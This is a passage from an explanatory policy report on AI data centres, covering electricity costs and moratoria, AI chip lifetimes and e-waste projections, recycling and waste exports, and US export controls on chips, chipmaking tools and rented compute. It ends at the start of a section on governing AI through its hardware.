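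Both remedies can keep electricity bills down but harm the health of people living near the data centre. If the new supply is a gas turbine beside the data centre, neighbours breathe its exhaust. If the data centre switches to diesel generators when its grid power is cut, the pollution may come on hot days, when ozone is already high. These rules therefore need strict air permits too, which Memphis did not have at first. Batteries, or pausing work that can wait, would avoid the problem.

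### Federal orders and company pledges

FERC ordered PJM in December 2025 to write clearer rules for data centres that connect directly to power stations. Two months earlier, the US energy secretary had asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts, a job states have traditionally handled. Consumer advocates from Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois told FERC that any such rules should preserve the states' authority. A complete solution is difficult because FERC controls the wholesale market while states decide how to divide the costs among retail customers.

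On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads the market monitor, told Utility Dive that they can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules. A company can pay for its own power lines, but everyone still pays the higher auction price. He argues that a separate auction is the only way for the companies to keep their promise.

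### Moratoria

Some places have stopped approving data centres. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The credit-rating agency Morningstar DBRS warned in July that growing opposition had led to some major projects being cancelled and could make others harder to finance.

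A moratorium gives officials time to write rules on noise, water and air pollution, and protects the people next to the proposed site while it lasts. It has much less effect on electricity bills, because if the developer moves to another county in PJM, the data centre adds the same demand to the same auction.

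## Retired hardware and electronic waste

Limits on grid power also affect how long data centres keep their chips. NVIDIA's B200, released in 2024, does about seven times as many calculations per second as an A100 and draws two and a half times the power. An owner who can't get a bigger grid connection can nearly triple a site's computing capacity by replacing working A100s with B200s.

Where power is easy to get, the electricity bill alone is a weak reason to retire a chip. An A100 uses perhaps 600 watts, including its share of the server and cooling, which costs about $420 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even at 50 cents an hour, renting it out 70 per cent of the time brings in about $3,100 a year. Space, staff and repairs also cost money, but rental prices would have to fall a long way before switching it off made sense.

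Some accelerators fail before their owners retire them. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty GPUs or GPU memory had interrupted Llama 3 training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault had been permanent, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed each year, and a little over half would have survived six years. Technicians can clear many such faults, so the true loss was probably smaller. Owners may also be able to slow wear by scheduling work according to each server's condition. UC Riverside (2025) describes a system that does this and reports that it extended a fleet's life by 1.6 years in simulations, though these are weak evidence about real servers.

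### How long AI chips stay in use

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so their accounts include an assumed lifetime. A longer lifetime makes each year's profit look higher. Microsoft and Google assume six years. In January 2025, Meta raised its assumed lifetime to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the lifetime of some servers from six years to five because AI hardware was improving faster. In November 2025, investor Michael Burry argued that the real figure was two or three years and that cloud companies were overstating their profits.

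Owners can keep using a machine after its accounting life ends, and what is known about actual use suggests longer lives than Burry's figure. Microsoft stopped renting out one line of V100 machines in September 2025, eight years after NVIDIA launched the chip. A Google executive said in late 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were fully used. *Study cuts projected AI server e-waste by 90%* (Daoud, 2026) reports that the data scientist Alex de Vries-Gao puts the median useful life of recent AI chips at close to four years, and that of AI servers at four to six. Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis* gives AI hardware a life of two to five years and says owners often replace it as soon as a new version appears.

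Shortages have probably lengthened the working lives of AI chips, since a customer who can't get a new chip may rent an old one. CoreWeave's chief executive said in November 2025 that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company rented them out again at 95 per cent of the original price. But CoreWeave and Google both benefit if investors believe that chips last. The size of the effect is unknown, because no large owner publishes how many accelerators it retires each year or how old they are.

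Replacing a chip can be better for the environment than keeping it, because a new chip may save more electricity than it took to make. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight NVIDIA cards released between 2015 and 2023 on the same image-recognition task. Whether an upgrade brought a net environmental benefit over six years depended on how heavily the owner used the machine, where it ran, and whether the comparison was about climate, water or metals. Better software settings alone made one card four times as efficient. The tests used single servers of the kind a university owns, which often stand idle, so replacement should bring a net benefit sooner in a busy data centre.

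### The projection of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes

The first major projection of AI's electronic waste (e-waste) came from Peng Wang and colleagues in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They estimated how much computing power large language models would need, converted that into a number of servers, assumed owners would discard each server after three years, and added up the materials. IBJ's *AI boom could unleash global surge in electronic waste* reports that the study's standard unit was a server with NVIDIA's H100 chip.

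The projected amount of waste depends mostly on the growth rate. *Garbage Out* gives four scenarios, with yearly growth of 41, 85, 115 and 136 per cent. The slowest leads to a total of 1.2 million tonnes of waste by 2030, and the fastest to 5 million. Some summaries, such as Scimex's *Generative AI could create 1,000 times more e-waste by 2030*, count from 2020 and others from 2023, but this makes almost no difference because the total for 2023 was only 2,600 tonnes.

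The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024) also gives a range of 400,000 to 2.5 million tonnes a year by 2030, which has caused confusion. The 2.5 million is the amount for the last year alone, while the study's 5 million is a running total. The two figures are consistent because when an amount doubles every year, the latest year accounts for about half the total.

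In the United Nations University report of June 2026, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues warn of up to 2.5 million tonnes of e-waste a year by 2030. They give no source and list no study of e-waste in their references, but the number exactly matches the yearly figure in Wang's fastest scenario. It is almost certainly the same estimate, so it shouldn't count as independent support for Wang's.

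The world produced 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, according to the UN's Global E-waste Monitor, which projects 82 million tonnes in 2030. Wang's highest yearly figure would be 3 per cent of the 2030 total. IBJ reports a range of 3 to 12 per cent, but 12 per cent would be almost 10 million tonnes, far more than in any of the scenarios.

Wang and colleagues also estimated that, under the fastest scenario, moving servers to lighter work for one extra year would cut total waste by 62 per cent, or 3.1 million tonnes, and that refurbishing processor modules for use in new AI servers would cut it by 42 per cent, or 2.1 million tonnes (Staub, 2024, *AI will increase e-scrap, but reuse can help*).

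Most of the 62 per cent saving is waste delayed until after the period the study covers. If every server lasts a year longer, the 2.5 million tonnes due in 2030 become waste in 2031, which alone accounts for four-fifths of the saving. Once the number of servers stops growing, using each one for four years instead of three cuts yearly waste by 25 per cent. This is still a large saving, but it depends on owners buying fewer new servers as a result.

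### Newer estimates

De Vries-Gao's study, published in February 2026, bases its estimate on the number of AI servers that factories can make, with TSMC's packaging capacity as the limit. It arrives at 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes a year in 2030 (VU Amsterdam, *New estimate of AI e-waste*, 2026). Apart from the longer lifetimes, Daoud attributes the lower result to Wang and colleagues counting every server that runs AI as AI hardware, although many also do other work. The 90 per cent reduction in Daoud's title is relative to Wang's fastest scenario. The new range is 44 to 67 per cent below the slowest scenario.

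A rough calculation supports the idea of a factory limit. The Vera Rubin rack weighs 25 kilograms per GPU, so 2.5 million tonnes would be 100 million accelerators. If accelerators last three years, TSMC would have to package all of them in 2027, but its planned capacity that year allows around 35 million, at about 15 accelerators per CoWoS wafer.

The same method suggests that de Vries-Gao's range could be too low. TSMC's capacity in 2025 was enough for about 9.5 million accelerators, or 240,000 tonnes of equipment, which would become waste in 2030 after five years of use. If accelerators last only four years, the waste in 2030 would be equipment made in 2026, when capacity was nearly twice as large, and could exceed 400,000 tonnes. Both totals are high estimates because many AI servers weigh less per chip than the Vera Rubin rack.

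The campaign group Basel Action Network, in *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026), expects AI to generate 8.6 to 13.1 million tonnes of e-waste a year by 2030. The group bases this on the industry's spending plans and also counts network, power and cooling equipment, as well as phones, computers and telecoms equipment that people replace early because of AI. The "40 to 60 times" in the title is relative to de Vries-Gao's upper figure, and the estimate is three to five times Wang's.

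| Estimate | What it counts | Tonnes a year in 2030 | Compared with all e-waste in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries-Gao | AI servers | 131,000 to 224,800 | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Generative AI servers | 400,000 to 2.5 million | 0.6% to 4% |
| Basel Action Network | All data-centre equipment and displaced devices | 8.6 to 13.1 million | 14% to 21% |

Servers are only part of the equipment, but large transformers and chillers usually last well over ten years, so most of those that developers install now should still be running in 2030. Phones replaced early would have become waste a year or two later anyway. The most credible estimate for AI servers alone is a few hundred thousand tonnes a year, which makes AI a small source of e-waste but one that is growing much faster than the rest.

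### Resale and shredding

Large owners usually hand retired servers to specialist firms that wipe, test and resell what they can. *E-Waste-Bench* (Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) points out that most retired drives, memory modules, power supplies and GPUs still have some use. Sorting them is slow because a part's value depends on its condition and exact part number. The researchers trained image-recognition models on photographs of data-centre parts, and one of the better models named the right type of part in 64 per cent of test pictures but in only 42 per cent of those from auctions and online marketplaces. Even two human annotators agreed only 74 per cent of the time.

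Only 793 of the project's 328,239 labelled photographs show SXM modules, the form in which NVIDIA sells many of its data-centre GPUs. This fits the other signs that owners are keeping their accelerators, though resellers may photograph these modules less often. SXM modules are awkward to reuse because they need a matching board and strong cooling.

Owners shred many working parts to protect the data on them. Hard disks and solid-state drives keep their contents without power, and some owners don't trust software to erase them. An accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power is off, so owners have much less reason to destroy the accelerator. Kees Baldé, an e-waste researcher at the United Nations, told Scientific American that big technology companies can afford to erase their data and dispose of the equipment properly.

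### Which metals recyclers recover

Formal recyclers handled a documented 22.3 per cent of the world's e-waste in 2022. The share for data-centre servers is probably higher, because a few large companies own them and can hire certified firms. Microsoft says it reused or recycled about 90 per cent of its servers and components in 2024.

A recycler removes the batteries, breaks up the casing, and sorts out steel with magnets and aluminium with electric currents. The circuit boards go to a copper smelter. Gold, silver and palladium dissolve in the molten copper, and the smelter separates them when it purifies the copper. Gallium, tantalum, tungsten and rare earths mostly combine with oxygen and end up in the slag, the stony waste that floats on top.

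Recovering tantalum and gallium from the slag would cost far more than the metals are worth. The 0.3 grams of tantalum in an ordinary server would sell for about 12 cents at $400 a kilogram, and ten milligrams of gallium for 1 cent at $1,000 a kilogram. Recyclers could remove tantalum capacitors from the boards before smelting, but few do. *Upcycling E-waste for sustainable innovation* (Dagwar, Kundu and Dutta, 2026) concludes that conventional recycling often fails to recover critical resources efficiently.

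Shredding hard disks makes their rare earths harder to recover, because fragments of the magnets stick to the steel. In August 2026 the United States began to require licences for exports of permanent magnets, lithium-ion batteries and tungsten scrap, according to S&P Global's *ERI CEO says scrap export curbs create opportunity for US recycling* (2026). The requirement keeps old magnets in the country, but recyclers still have to separate them from the steel.

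*Garbage Out* puts the value of the metals in Wang's projected waste at $14 billion to $28 billion. Even spread over 5 million tonnes, $28 billion would be $5,600 a tonne, nearly four times the average for e-waste, and recyclers would have to recover almost all the metal to get it. Reusing the hardware is worth much more than recycling it. The copper in an A100 would sell for about $14 at $10 a kilogram, and the gold for less than $6 at $130 a gram, while working A100s still sold for thousands of dollars in 2025.

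### Exports and the Basel Convention

The Star's *‘Hidden tsunami’ of US e-waste* (2025) reports that a two-year investigation by Basel Action Network found at least ten American companies exporting used electronics to Asia and the Middle East. Malaysia was the main destination, and e-waste may have made up 6 per cent of all American exports there between 2023 and 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The investigation covered used electronics in general, so it doesn't show how many AI servers are exported.

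Workers at informal sites burn cables for copper and dissolve circuit boards in acid for gold. Guiyu, in southern China, was once one of the largest of these sites. In 2004, researchers tested 226 young children and found blood lead averaging 15.3 micrograms per decilitre in Guiyu and 9.9 in a neighbouring town without the industry. Either level can harm a child's brain. A 2013 review in *The Lancet Global Health* linked e-waste exposure with stillbirths, premature births and low birthweight, although many of the studies couldn't fully separate e-waste exposure from other pollution. A modern server contains less lead than the old televisions and cables processed at these sites, but burning any circuit board can release dioxins.

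The Basel Convention, the main treaty on trade in waste, has since January 2025 required exporters to get the importing country's consent for all e-waste. Before then, the requirement covered only hazardous e-waste. A separate amendment bans the richer countries that have accepted it from sending hazardous waste to poorer ones. The European Union also bans exports of non-hazardous e-waste to countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

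The United States never ratified the convention. Members may not trade e-waste with the United States without a separate agreement, so a Malaysian company that imports American e-waste can break the treaty's rules while the American exporter breaks no law at home. Scientific American notes that 25 states have e-waste policies but that no federal law requires electronics recycling.

The treaty covers waste but not equipment that the exporter has tested and found to work. This exception lets poorer countries buy cheap computers. It also gives dishonest exporters a reason to label scrap as equipment for reuse, and customs officers can't easily test a container full of servers.

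### Reuse and chip tracking

Resale also makes chips harder to track. A new accelerator usually goes to one of a few large companies, in a data center visible in satellite images. After four to six years, it may pass through several brokers to a buyer unknown to NVIDIA or any government. A chip registry would lose track of it unless every reseller reported the sale, and retired equipment already disappears easily in the scrap trade.

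How much retired chips matter depends on the aim of the policy. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the capacity that existed four years ago is less than 1 per cent of today's total (1/3.3⁴). Second-hand chips could therefore hardly help anyone catch up with the leading developers. But a buyer who collected 25,000 old A100s, about the number reportedly used to train GPT-4, could repeat that training. If governments want to keep a fixed level of capability from certain actors, old chips remain a concern for as long as they work.

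Export controls can also create waste. Wang and colleagues estimated that restrictions on advanced chips could raise the total by up to 14 per cent, because affected countries would need more servers to make up for their lower efficiency. The restrictions also make used accelerators more attractive to buyers in those countries.

Owners can avoid much of the conflict by reusing chips themselves. The extra year in Wang's calculation comes from moving a server to lighter work in the same data centre, so its owner and location stay the same. For equipment that leaves the data centre, refurbishers already read the part number to set a price, so recording the serial number and the buyer's name would add little work, at least for honest firms.

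A stricter government could require owners to destroy the accelerator but let them sell the rest of the server. This would waste very little metal, because a technician could first remove the heat sink, which contains nearly all the copper. The expensive loss would be the working chip, which might have gone to a university that can't afford a new one. If the university bought a new one anyway, manufacturing it would cause more emissions.

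## Export controls on chips, chipmaking tools and rented compute

Export controls are rules by which a state bans people from sending certain goods, technology or services abroad, or requires them to get permission first. For example, an American university can sell old accelerators to another American university without a licence, but to ship them to China it must apply for one from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. The American controls, which mainly target China, have covered AI chips and chipmaking machines since October 2022, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024 and rented compute since November 2026.

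### Thresholds, licences and lists

The bureau decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. NVIDIA's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a designer can't get under the threshold by favouring shorter numbers. Some chips below the threshold also need a licence if they have high performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips.

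Officials may still grant the licence. Under a "presumption of denial" they reject nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one. The government can therefore turn a near-ban into regular trade, or the reverse, without changing the threshold for requiring a licence.

The Entity List is the bureau's blacklist of foreign firms. Suppliers need a licence to sell these firms almost anything that American export law covers, including ordinary goods. Huawei has been on the list since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. It suspended this change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The suspension was part of the truce that also paused some of China's mineral controls.

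### The foreign direct product rule

Most AI chips never pass through the United States on their way to a customer in Asia. The foreign direct product rule lets the American government control them anyway. It applies to a foreign-made item that meets two conditions:

- The item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product.
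- The item, its destination or its buyer is one that the rule covers, such as an AI chip above the threshold that is going to China.

Every leading-edge fab uses American machines, and nearly every chip designer uses American software. If a Chinese company designs an accelerator and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it.

The United States used this power in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, and in October 2022 it extended the rule to AI chips bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 rewrote the version of the rule that applies to advanced computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this version now covers destinations worldwide, and that the bureau kept this scope when it formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

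Foreign companies comply because Washington can blacklist them too, and TSMC could not run its fabs for long without American parts and maintenance. But a foundry can only refuse a forbidden customer if it can identify them. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei accelerator and found a die made by TSMC, which had apparently produced it for another Chinese design company. Since January 2025, due-diligence rules from the Bureau of Industry and Security have required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless a trusted designer or packaging company shows otherwise.

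### Why the Netherlands and Japan had to cooperate

American law is less effective at restricting chipmaking tools. ASML and Japan's Nikon make the most advanced DUV lithography machines, and Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in coating, deposition and etching. If the United States alone had restricted its toolmakers, Chinese fabs could have bought many of the same kinds of machine from Japan and kept buying lithography machines from ASML. The restrictions would have reduced American companies' sales without slowing China much.

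The United States negotiated with the Netherlands and Japan over controls on their chipmaking machines, and the three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Washington could have tried to control the machines through the foreign direct product rule, since they contain American parts or chips made with American technology, but toolmakers that expect such orders have a reason to design the American parts out. Washington also had reason to seek the two governments' cooperation, because only the exporting country's customs officers can stop a machine at the border, and its officials know its companies best.

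Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines that September and added two older models a year later. Neither country's rules name China. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* created a version of the foreign direct product rule for tools but exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with similar controls of their own.

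The negotiations gave Chinese fabs time to stock up. In the first quarter of 2024, China accounted for 49 per cent of ASML's machine sales, compared with 14 per cent in 2022.

### Changes since 2022

| Date | American change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips, for tools for advanced Chinese fabs, and for Americans who work for such fabs |
| October 2023 | New performance thresholds and more tools |
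| December 2024 | Controls on HBM and more tools, and 140 more firms on the Entity List |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for AI chips worldwide (abandoned in May) |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for NVIDIA's H20 (government agreed in July to grant licences) |
| September 2025 | Entity List restrictions extended to firms' subsidiaries (suspended in November) |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200 sales to China |
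| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries |

Chip designers have repeatedly built products to fit the rules. The 2022 threshold also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so NVIDIA sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which does much less arithmetic but has fast memory, which helps greatly when a model answers users' questions.

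The December 2024 rules applied to Samsung's and SK Hynix's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through the foreign direct product rule. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes all 140 newly listed firms as involved in developing and producing advanced chips.

US export policy changed direction several times in 2025. The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) also restricted exports of some models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April and allowed them again in July, but by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

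### The H200 and sales to China

The current rule on sales to China dates from 15 January 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits, but NVIDIA's B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

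The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay deliveries to American customers and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) adds that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff.

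Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China also required import licences, and the first deliveries arrived in August (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). American licences allowed up to 100,000 chips per company, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

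Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in a single quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). That is about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. On 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes this as casting doubt on the whole arrangement.

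Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the US Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore serve customers in Beijing as long as the chips stayed in Malaysia. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres.

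The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this. It concerns companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. For simplicity, "Chinese companies" below stands for all of them. The main duties are:

- **Chip suppliers** need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
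- **Data-centre owners and operators** need a licence if they begin to provide that much access later, even if they had no part in the original sale.
- **Data centres that already provided it** must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face possible restrictions on future exports to them.
- **Suppliers, data centres and foreign foundries** must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them directly or indirectly.

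The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. A single Vera Rubin rack can exceed it on NVIDIA's highest performance figure. A data centre at the limit, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would take roughly two years to repeat GPT-4's training, so the rule covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. Operators must count the chips at all sites that work together over a network. They also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American content.

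The rule makes two allowances for Chinese customers. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media. Officials will also review licence applications for rented compute case by case, whereas they presume denial when a Chinese company wants to own restricted chips abroad. The same chips can run a recommender or train a chatbot, so enforcing the exemption depends on knowing how customers use them.

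Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt. The exemption requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The bureau may also punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. The rule gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip is not a restricted AI chip when its designer is in a country to which exports need a licence.

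The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published it. The earlier dates in circulation refer to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated 15 November, and to the text's public display on the 16th. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the bureau may still revise the rule.

Its scope depends on where the customer is headquartered, not where the data centre is. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), for example, wrongly presents it as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries.

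Data-centre deals made before the November rule may cause disputes. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about their legality open to challenge. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already confirmed, in guidance of 31 May 2026, that Chinese-owned firms need a licence for advanced chips wherever the firms are located.

### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

Smugglers generally hide the real buyer of a chip behind companies in other countries, so outsiders know little about how many chips are smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had entered China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

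The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of NVIDIA chips. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, writes that the company is suspected of diverting chips to China in violation of American controls. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed has said that it obeys the law, and NVIDIA said in 2025 that its inquiries had found no reason to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

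Megaspeed could have been acting legally before November 2026 if it only rented chips in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, but not if it sent the chips to China without a licence.

### China's compute, chips and memory

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered only a fraction of all AI chips, and Chinese owners had reasons not to disclose their systems, so China's true share may be higher.

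China's own chip output adds fairly little. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of dies from TSMC. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would supply about 5 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire had worked on the controls in the Biden administration, and low Chinese output supports the case for keeping them, because China then can't easily replace American chips.

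The controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may now matter more than the chip controls. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main supplier left once China's stockpile runs out, to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Huawei Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that would be enough for only 250,000 chips.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and in late 2026 they are still some months behind. The compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly 4.5-fold a year, which means it grows by a factor of only 2.4 in seven months (4.5^(7/12)).

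China's overall shortage of compute is much worse than that. One explanation for the difference is that Chinese developers concentrate their compute on a few large training runs. They also learn from published research and have developed efficient methods of their own. OpenAI has also accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of training on the output of OpenAI's models. The shortage then affects a company's best model less than it affects how many experiments the company can run and how many users it can serve. Chinese companies can partly get around the limit on users by publishing their models' weights, because anyone with American chips can then run the models.

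### Do controls slow China or speed up its self-sufficiency?

Chinese developers provide some of the best evidence that controls slow them down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of the R1 model that made it famous in January 2025, on 2,048 NVIDIA H800s. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek's next model was delayed because the company had tried to train it on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to NVIDIA's.

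Those who think the controls backfire argue that they have given Chinese chipmakers more customers. Before 2022, Chinese cloud companies preferred NVIDIA, so Huawei had few large buyers to help it improve its chips and software. NVIDIA's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. James reports that Chinese-made chips dominated that market by August 2026. Chinese toolmakers have gained too. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers.

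However, Huawei can lead the Chinese market while Chinese developers still have too few chips. It also started far behind NVIDIA. If Huawei's output is 4 per cent of NVIDIA's, it has to grow 25-fold relative to NVIDIA's to catch up. If NVIDIA's output grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has since 2022, and Huawei's grows fivefold a year, catching up would take nearly eight years.

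China also wanted self-sufficiency well before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and SMIC was already shipping a 7-nanometre chip before October 2022. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese suppliers paying customers, but lifting them would not end it. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing limited imports, so American permission did little to win the market back. This is imperfect evidence of how China would respond to a lasting repeal, because Chinese buyers had good reason to expect Washington to reverse its policy again.

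A ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers, while limits on tools and HBM restrict how much they can make. On present evidence, the controls together have substantially cut China's compute and delayed its best models by months. They could leave the United States with less leverage in the 2030s if China succeeds in building its own EUV machines and HBM.

### What American companies lose

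NVIDIA earned $17.1 billion in China in the year to January 2025, or 13 per cent of its revenue. The H20 restriction in April 2025 led NVIDIA to take a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. The $2.4 billion of H200 sales in autumn 2026 was only about 2 per cent of its quarterly revenue, which Xinhua put at $115.8 billion. Huang had argued that giving up the Chinese market was a "disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News, and had estimated that the market could be worth $50 billion a year.

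That estimate overstates the loss while chips are scarce. NVIDIA can't make enough accelerators for its other customers, so most of the wafers and HBM it doesn't use for China can go into chips for them. The loss will be larger if supply catches up with demand, or if Chinese competitors use their protected home market to start exporting.

Toolmakers have more difficulty replacing lost Chinese sales, because there may be no equivalent to a new Chinese fab elsewhere. Before the rule on listed firms' subsidiaries was suspended, Applied Materials expected the rule to cost it $600 million in its 2026 financial year. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied earlier controls on Chinese firms and found that American suppliers lost a total of about $130 billion in stock-market value. That figure reflects investors' expectations, so it doesn't measure lost sales.

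### Denying compute and making AI safer

The controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The stated reason for the limits in the November 2026 rule is that China could use advanced AI to produce weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The controls may reduce those dangers if they work, but they do not address the risk that an American developer trains a dangerous model or fails to control one.

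A lead could make AI safer if the leading developers used some of it to test their models. A company seven months ahead could test for three months and still be first. But it could also use all seven months to build something more powerful, and the export rules don't prevent that. In the five countries with new licence requirements, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt whether or not they have tested their models.

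Fewer well-equipped developers could also make an international agreement easier to reach and to check. But a government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind may be less willing to sign one. Chinese developers that are short of compute may also cut back on safety tests to free up chips for training.

Licences could serve safety more directly. An exporter seeking case-by-case review of an H200 sale must already make nine certifications, on matters such as the chip's performance, supplies for American customers and the buyer's security. The bureau could add a certification that the buyer will test large models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Requiring the same of American developers would take a separate law, because they need no export licence for chips they use at home.

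## Monitoring and limiting AI development through its hardware

An export licence controls who may buy a chip, but it gives officials little information about what the buyer does with it. Through compute governance, officials could also use chips and data centres to find out who is training large models and, if necessary, stop them. Most proposals of this kind build on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

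Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is worth governing because it matters so much. The amount used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, and more compute has reliably made models more capable. They also argue that governing it is practical, for four reasons:

- Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
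- Whoever holds a chip can exclude other people from using it, whereas anyone can copy published data or algorithms.
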